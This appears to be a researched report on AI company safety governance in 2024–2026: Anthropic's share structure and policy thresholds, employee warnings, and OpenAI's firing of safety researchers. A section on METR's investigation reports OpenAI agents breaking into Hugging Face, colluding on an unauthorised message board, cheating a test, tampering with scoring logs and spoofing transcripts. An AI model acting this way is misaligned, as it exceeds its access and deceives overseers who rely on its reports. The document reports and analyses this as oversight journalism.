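Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors pursue social aims as well as profit. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale.

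The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders hold most of the power at Anthropic. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic's shares. The co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder questions through a single special share, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this vote. The founders lose control only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share.

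This structure supports Anthropic's claim that public investors who want faster growth will not be able to replace the directors or force the founders to cut spending on safety. It gives less support to the idea that an independent body can restrain the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

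Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, which gives it better information. It still has no general power to block a model release, although it can influence one indirectly through the directors it elects.

Anthropic's case differs from the disputes at Google and OpenAI, where researchers lost arguments to managers with other priorities. No outside shareholder or product manager had the power to impose the 2026 revision on Anthropic's founders. Under the policy's rules, the board had to approve the change after consulting the Trust, so the bodies meant to protect the company's mission did not prevent it. Giving power to people who care about safety may change many decisions, such as how much to spend on research, but at Anthropic it did not remove the pressure to keep up with rivals.

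The founders may sincerely believe that pausing alone would make the world less safe. They also own large stakes in a company that would lose business if it paused. Both are reasons not to pause, and we can't tell from the policy texts which mattered more.

The company's finances have also made a pause harder. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. During a pause, it could still earn money from its existing models and use some of that computing power to serve customers. But commitments this large depend on rapid growth and fit poorly with the company's 2023 promise to plan its finances for a possible pause.

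### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build better models, every other danger could arrive before people are prepared for it. In the May 2025 edition, Anthropic set the highest version of this threshold at two years of normal progress in one year, whether observed or projected.

It defined normal progress by multiplying three estimates of annual growth between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training.

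4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two normal years would therefore multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. Anthropic kept the idea of two years of progress in one when it rewrote the policy. In April 2026 it added that it meant doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve, which is harder than doubling its researchers' productivity. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

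On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in amended share-offering documents that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, however, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had in 2024 and most of 2025.

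The threshold is also close to the centre of Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz interpreted the October filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, even though Dario Amodei was by then calling for the whole industry to slow down.

When a model meets the threshold, version 3.0 calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of the company's AI development, and closer testing of its models' behaviour. An outside reviewer must also examine any Risk Report on such a model if the public version omits important information. Version 3.0 requires a pause only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies, and Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival was close because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

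Under the old policy, the same announcement would have required Anthropic to adopt far stronger safeguards, or to pause if it could not, unless it used the exception for competitors. Critics can fairly point out that the company removed this requirement less than nine months before it would have applied. But Karnofsky had warned that a burdensome requirement would discourage staff from admitting that a model had reached the threshold. Once the requirement was gone, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof.

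## Employees who warned the public, 2024 to 2026

The disputes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took place mostly inside the companies, and outsiders learned of them from leaks and farewell messages. Employees addressed the public directly three times between June 2024 and September 2026. Thirteen current and former staff signed a letter about their freedom to speak, more than 1,100 signed one about the pace of AI development, and a little-known engineer resigned with a warning in a series of posts on X that spread far more widely than either letter.

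### The "right to warn" letter, June 2024

Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI withdrew its threat to departing employees' equity. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees, so Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

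The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, they said, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except their employers. Ordinary whistleblower protection did little to help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

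They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets;
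- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth request was the boldest, but the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should try it first. None of the four requests would have changed how a company trained or tested its models. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

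OpenAI met some of the signatories' requests by dropping its nondisparagement terms and running an anonymous hotline, but the signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. Anthropic later made its own promise about nondisparagement. It does not seem to have granted the fourth request, since confidentiality agreements still prevented Mrinank Sharma from sharing his internal documents in 2026.

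The former OpenAI employees who signed the letter risked less than they would have a month earlier. The press covered the letter, and that summer members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and asked how it treated its staff.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a much shorter letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

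The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this technology and these rules as a way to slow development if that ever became necessary. People who wanted such a way to exist could therefore sign even if they disagreed about when to use it.

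The signatories were far more senior than those of 2024. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list made on the first day, includes Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its research chief Mark Chen, along with Saachi Jain, Jan Leike and John Schulman. Nanda signed again. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day and had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The final count for OpenAI may be higher than the first day's. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them that autumn, says that 394 of the company's employees had signed. The letter also credits its co-author Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing".

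Signing the letter carried little risk for most people, because their bosses had signed it and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 of the first-day signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The employers' support made the letter look more credible, but it also suggests that the letter required little of them. Its one request was to the government, and it committed no company to slow down.

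Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher, and Jacob Coxon were among those who signed the letter as Anthropic employees. Six weeks later, they drew more attention to the subject than the letter had.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On 8 September Coxon, who was 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said he had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. His job was to help make models more capable, and he was not on a safety team. He accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself.

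An Anthropic researcher who quit said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. People at Anthropic understood the stakes, the researcher wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly. He also claimed that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private.

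Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to say what people should do. This is only partly fair, because Coxon wrote in one post of the thread that a solution might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*). That was a bigger demand than anything in the July letter.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He resigned after four months, two months before the equity would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Anthropic was then preparing for a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, so he may have lost a lot of money. Unlike Leike, who may have risked equity he already owned, Coxon had not yet earned his.

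Critics said Coxon had barely worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, passed on a report that he had stayed about six weeks, or a few months at most. He was already at Anthropic when he signed the July list, exactly six weeks before he resigned, so he stayed at least that long. Either way, he had spent most of his three years at OpenAI, and his knowledge of Anthropic was recent.

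The first post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini, and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo. These figures count how often X displayed the post, so the number of people who read it must be smaller. The claim that AI "could kill us all" came in a later post, which had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. Most people who saw the first post probably didn't read that far in the thread.

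### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within hours: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that this "could happen in the next few years". A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

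These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate, not an experimental result. He also defended his employer, writing that Anthropic was "trying its best", a more favourable judgment than Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

Hubinger's most informative statement was that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He helps lead that work, and the admission was awkward for a company that markets itself on safety. Some people nevertheless saw his post as a calculated attempt to advertise Anthropic's power before its share offering, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

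On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an essay published the day before, he had called for the industry to pace its work, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to respond to it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said that month that development should slow down.

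### The response in Congress

Lawmakers reacted more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to a Reuters report carried in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that dozens of members had called for urgent action within three days, but they wanted quite different things:

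| Member of Congress | What they called for |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Senator Ted Cruz (Republican) | Rules on catastrophic risks, in a bill he was writing with Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar |
| Representative Ted Lieu (Democrat) | A "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down any AI system |
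| Senator Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | A bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress on AI |
| Representative Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | "Deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" that would still let AI flourish |

Cruz's support was the most surprising, because he had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. He now called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together on one bill, which would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed a catastrophic risk. The dates make this doubtful. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had already spent "quite a while" on the legislation. By then Lieu also had a bill ready, and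 Sanders was drafting his. Coxon's post did give these proposals far more publicity.

One senior Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, doubted the warning and told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility, but agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better. The lawmaker also supported a select committee, partly because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

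House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Joe Morelle, a Democrat from New York, said it should be among the top priorities of the next Congress.

Later in September Sanders and Casar introduced the bill they had promised, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. By early December Congress had passed neither the Act nor any of the other proposals in the table, and Sanders was still urging the Senate to act.

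President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". In late September he signed an agreement that listed voluntary steps for AI companies and largely left them to police themselves, according to an Associated Press report in WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

### Testimony in New York

Coxon repeated his warning on 5 October, when he testified to the New York City Council. The witness list also included Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind; Kokotajlo, who had signed the 2024 letter; and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after Speaker Julie Menin's office warned that the Council could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

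Coxon told the Council that AI could bring great benefits, but that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", which could end in extinction. He blamed a start-up habit of breaking things and fixing them later, which he thought acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for such a powerful technology. When Menin asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know," and did not think the exact percentage mattered. The companies' representatives stressed their commitment to safety and were open to some of the Council's ideas.

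The New York City Council was considering bills to require outside validation of some AI systems before deployment in the city, to let people sue developers for certain harms, and to pay whistleblowers a share of any fines. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, quoted Menin saying whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". A city can do little about how a company trains its models elsewhere, but the hearing got current staff and their critics to answer questions in the same room, which neither of the open letters had done.

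### Why the third warning travelled further

More senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The fairest comparison is with two earlier resignations for which view counts exist:

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity at stake | Possibly vested equity | None reported | Unvested equity |
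| Support from inside | Altman said he was right | None comparable | Hubinger, Marks and Benton |
| Hugging Face break-in already public | No | No | Yes |
| Time until the next national election | Nearly six months | Nearly nine months | Eight weeks |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | 169 million in five days |

How much the employees stood to lose explains little of how widely their warnings spread. Leike may have had more to lose than Coxon, yet Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views. Axios did not report that Coxon had given up his equity until the evening of 9 September, and by its count the post passed 110 million views at about that time. Giving up the equity probably made people who had heard of him take him more seriously, but few of those who shared the post on the first day could have known about it.

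His colleagues' support is a better explanation. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply, and paddo argues that it spread because of this support, since companies had met earlier resignations with silence. But Leike's resignation did not meet with silence, because Altman publicly agreed with him. The July letter caused less of a stir even though more than a thousand insiders supported it, so support from inside was evidently not enough by itself. Unlike Altman, Hubinger was blunt about extinction and gave a number that anyone could repeat. But he replied so soon after Coxon posted that only hour-by-hour view counts could show how much his reply added.

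Public attitudes had also changed. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) cites growing worry about jobs and data centres, as well as the Hugging Face break-in as a concrete example of AI going wrong. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

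Comparing Coxon with Sharma supports this explanation. Both left Anthropic within the same seven months with broad warnings about the world's future, but the later warning reached far more people. Between February and September, the break-in became public, opposition to data centres grew into a majority, and the elections drew near. Because these changes overlapped, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The July letter offers a small clue, since it appeared just after OpenAI disclosed the break-in but did not produce a reaction on this scale.

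The election, then eight weeks away, explains the politicians' behaviour better than the public's. Members of Congress had an obvious reason to speak about a subject that frightened voters, and with so few days left in session, they could do so without having to vote on anything. The election is a less obvious reason for members of the public to share posts about superintelligence.

Publicity also helped. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, according to paddo, and he began making media appearances the same day. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. Arranging newspaper coverage before an announcement is normal, and it cannot explain why the post was so popular.

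Some of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A small accident, such as which account shares a post first, can start one. Cascades spread true and false claims equally well, so Coxon's 169 million views don't show that he is more likely to be right than Sharma or Leike.

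## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Four days before Coxon testified in New York, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three replied that they had been doing their jobs, and Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

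Korbak and colleagues described their careers in the letter they published a week later. Korbak wrote his doctoral thesis on using reinforcement learning to align language models, then worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he helped write the company's safety strategy and investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside group that studies misaligned AI, and was among the first to notice that models could detect when they were being tested. At OpenAI he worked on alignment tests. Wang, who had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, helped run OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

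Before joining OpenAI, the three had also started *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with researchers from across the industry on the value of being able to read a model's reasoning. They continued to work on that subject at the company, and two of the four allegations against them involve it.

### METR's investigation of the break-in

Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July OpenAI announced that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI asked for the assessment but did not pay METR for it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

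Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises, according to the introduction to their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published it on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its own technical report.

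The break-in was much larger than outsiders had thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents, rather than one or two, had attacked Hugging Face directly. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

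Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, wrote that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on the whole ExploitGym test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so they could not assume that an agent's record of its own work was accurate.

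OpenAI had some control over what the authors saw. It limited the period in scope to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs its staff had noticed in May and June. It could also redact the report, although the authors wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. METR's investigators had only six days inside an unfamiliar company and needed someone to explain its systems and find the right records. Korbak's role therefore involved discussing an embarrassing failure in detail with outsiders.

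### From the first report to OpenAI's reply

On 1 October, the *Journal* reported that the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI said that day that the three had acted "outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work", but it gave no details.

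On 8 October the researchers published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Each researcher also posted a short account on X.

OpenAI responded the next morning in its own post, accusing the researchers of a "significant breach of trust". It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

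OpenAI gave *Fortune* slightly more detail, saying it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers that included a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

### The four allegations

OpenAI did not publish a list of its allegations, so the public knows them mainly from the three researchers it accused. Korbak and Wang repeated what they said the company had told them, and all three responded to rumours.

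Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He also said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

That reply only partly answers the charge. By his account, the complaint was about how he communicated, and someone whose job is to talk to investigators can still tell them something he shouldn't. The letter says he "made every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, so he may have made an honest mistake. OpenAI has not said what he shared. METR received his messages and could check part of his story, but other outsiders cannot.

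**Material shared with other companies.** Balesni was organising an effort to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. The three wrote that he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

If senior people supported the project, it is harder to portray him as acting without the company's knowledge. But supporting a project does not mean approving every document, and outsiders would need to see what he sent to judge whether he had removed enough. It is also unclear whether the *Journal*'s report of sharing with a safety organisation referred to this work, Korbak's dealings with METR, or both.

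Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She and her colleagues said that she had received access for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. They wrote that messages to the executive appeared among her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

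This account should be the easiest of the four to verify, because the events it describes would have left access logs, at least two requests to IT and a message to the executive. If those records support her account, dismissing her for this alone would look very harsh. OpenAI may have had other evidence against her, but it has not published any.

On 1 September *The Information* reported on a secret technique behind Astra and on concerns that it could make the model harder to monitor. The three researchers denied being the source and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive to leak it, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

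Their argument about motive is reasonable but not strong. Companies may well talk less freely after a leak, but someone alarmed by a technique could also leak it to put pressure on the developer. OpenAI did not publicly accuse them of this leak. The journalists presumably know who their source was but have a professional duty not to say.

The researchers also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They said OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had not been able to respond.

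### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI had good reasons to be strict about information. It had recently released a model that it rated Critical for cyberattacks, and details of how agents had escaped from a test could help attackers. Sharing a training technique, including one that makes models harder to monitor, could also help competitors adopt it. A company can't let each researcher decide which secrets are safe to share, even if the researcher means well.

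OpenAI's silence about the details does not prove that it has something to hide. Employers often avoid discussing former staff in public for legal reasons, and a precise description of what the three researchers had shared might reveal the information OpenAI wanted to protect.

Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team before leaving OpenAI in July, accepted part of this argument. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had told the public too little, because it matters a great deal what kind of information could justify such a drastic and potentially damaging step.

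The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI called its policies "clear", while the researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be right if OpenAI had firm general rules on confidentiality but no settled guidance on what to tell an outside investigator. Korbak might then have broken a general rule while following his colleagues' accepted practice. This would not explain Wang's case, which did not involve outside investigators.

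### What the researchers asked for

The letter ends with three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR or restrict what auditors could see.
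- It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. As long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, the three wrote, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
- It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

The second request would be the hardest for OpenAI to meet, because it could mean giving up a design that made a model more capable. The researchers pointed out that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The third would be much easier, because OpenAI could publish rules on outside contacts without discussing anyone's dismissal.

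They wanted those rules because they believed their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They wrote that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, everyone there was "left guessing where the line is". Staff who don't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all similar conversations, including ones the company would have allowed. Secrecy about the reasons could therefore discourage safety work even if the dismissals were fair.

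They offered little evidence for this fear. They had an interest in describing the dismissals as harmful, and they named no current employee who had stopped raising concerns. But frightened employees probably wouldn't agree to be named, so the lack of names is only weak evidence against the claim.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the *Journal*'s story, news broke that David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety team's work on transparency. According to ifeng, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases.

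Robinson explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic*, writing that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which become larger as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he cited the Hugging Face break-in.

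Robinson compared AI companies with the nuclear power and aviation industries, which assume that people will make mistakes and so plan carefully and use several layers of protection. If one layer fails, another should prevent a disaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him as saying that an "occasional and inevitable human error" then does much less harm. He thought AI companies did not know how to work this way but could learn from people who did.

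OpenAI's handling of the June alert supports his argument, because no second safeguard stopped the test after the on-call staff let it continue. The nuclear comparison is less helpful for deciding what the extra layers should be. Nuclear engineers understand reactor failures much better than anyone understands frontier models, and a layer such as reading a model's reasoning may weaken as models improve.

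Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported OpenAI's reply that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. That week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests, so the company's internal checks could still stop a release.

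Some readers online were cynical about the essay and said people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose their equity. That is a fair request when judging Robinson's motives, but it has little bearing on whether redundant safeguards would make AI safer.

Robinson chose to leave, and his complaint was about how OpenAI manages risk. Bot Mutiny pointed out that TechCrunch had reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he again called the culture broken in an NPR interview on 10 October. His criticism makes it more plausible that OpenAI put speed ahead of caution, but it is not evidence that the company punished Korbak, Wang or Balesni for objecting.

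### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who committed similar breaches. The case would look like ordinary enforcement if the company had also dismissed product or research staff, but retaliation would be more likely if it had only warned them. Gebru's colleagues at Google made a similar comparison, showing that the company often approved papers after the deadline it accused her of missing.

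OpenAI also fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Superalignment team and reportedly an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". But the 2024 firings fit either explanation, because they do not show how OpenAI treated leaks by people in other departments.

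How the investigation began also bears on whether the dismissals were retaliation. An inquiry into the September leak could have led managers to examine many people's messages and discover unrelated breaches. That would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once for such different conduct, but it is only a guess. If the inquiry began just after the three had objected to a decision about Astra, and looked only at them, that would suggest retaliation.

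For each researcher, a reviewer would also need records of the rules in force on the day, the material exchanged and any approval from a manager. The board's Safety and Security Committee is well placed to request these records, since it oversees safety at OpenAI and the researchers addressed their letter to it. A court could order OpenAI to produce them if one of the three sued. A reviewer might well reach different conclusions about each researcher.

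OpenAI continued to work with METR and in mid-November named it as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but it has not done so. The agreement is not enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed them.

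## Why some teams were closed and others lasted

Between September 2022 and July 2026, four companies closed eight safety teams, counting OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose closure the company denies. The table omits Google because the company dismissed the two leaders of its Ethical AI team but kept the team.

| Team | Months | Company's explanation | Who made it public | Where the work went | Written promise that lapsed |
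|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Start date unclear | Still committed to the team's goals | *Wall Street Journal* | Other Meta teams, with no guarantee of jobs | None known |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | At least 10 | Heavy financial losses | Part of a public mass layoff | Almost nowhere; one member stayed | None known |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | At least 26 | Part of 10,000 layoffs | Schiffer and Newton | Product groups; the Office of Responsible AI remained | None known |
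| Meta, Responsible AI | 47 to 58 | Staff should be closer to core products | *The Information* | Generative AI products and infrastructure | None known |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | 10 | Deeper integration with research | Press reports | Other research groups | The 20% computing pledge, unless other teams' work counts |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Start date unclear | None in Brundage's farewell message | Brundage, its leader | The chief economist's group, Mission Alignment and others | None known |
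| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 16 | Members would do similar work elsewhere | Platformer | Various teams | None known |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | 33 | Deeper integration with model development | *Financial Times* | Specialists under Saachi Jain | None known; the 2023 framework gave the team tasks by name, but the 2025 version did not |

Superalignment lasted from 5 July 2023 to 17 May 2024, a little over 10 of the 48 months it had given itself to solve its problem. Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months, from 25 September 2024 to early February 2026. Preparedness began in late October 2023, so it lasted 33 months if it ended in late July 2026. If it never closed, as OpenAI says, it is now more than three years old.

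Journalists broke the news of six of the eight closures. Brundage disclosed the end of AGI Readiness himself, though *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes the news as "buried" in the post announcing his departure.

The companies also gave similar explanations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the 2026 restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. Meta had said much the same about its Responsible AI team, as had OpenAI about Superalignment two years before the restructuring. Because companies give this explanation so readily, outsiders need other evidence to judge whether it is true.

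### Teams that lasted

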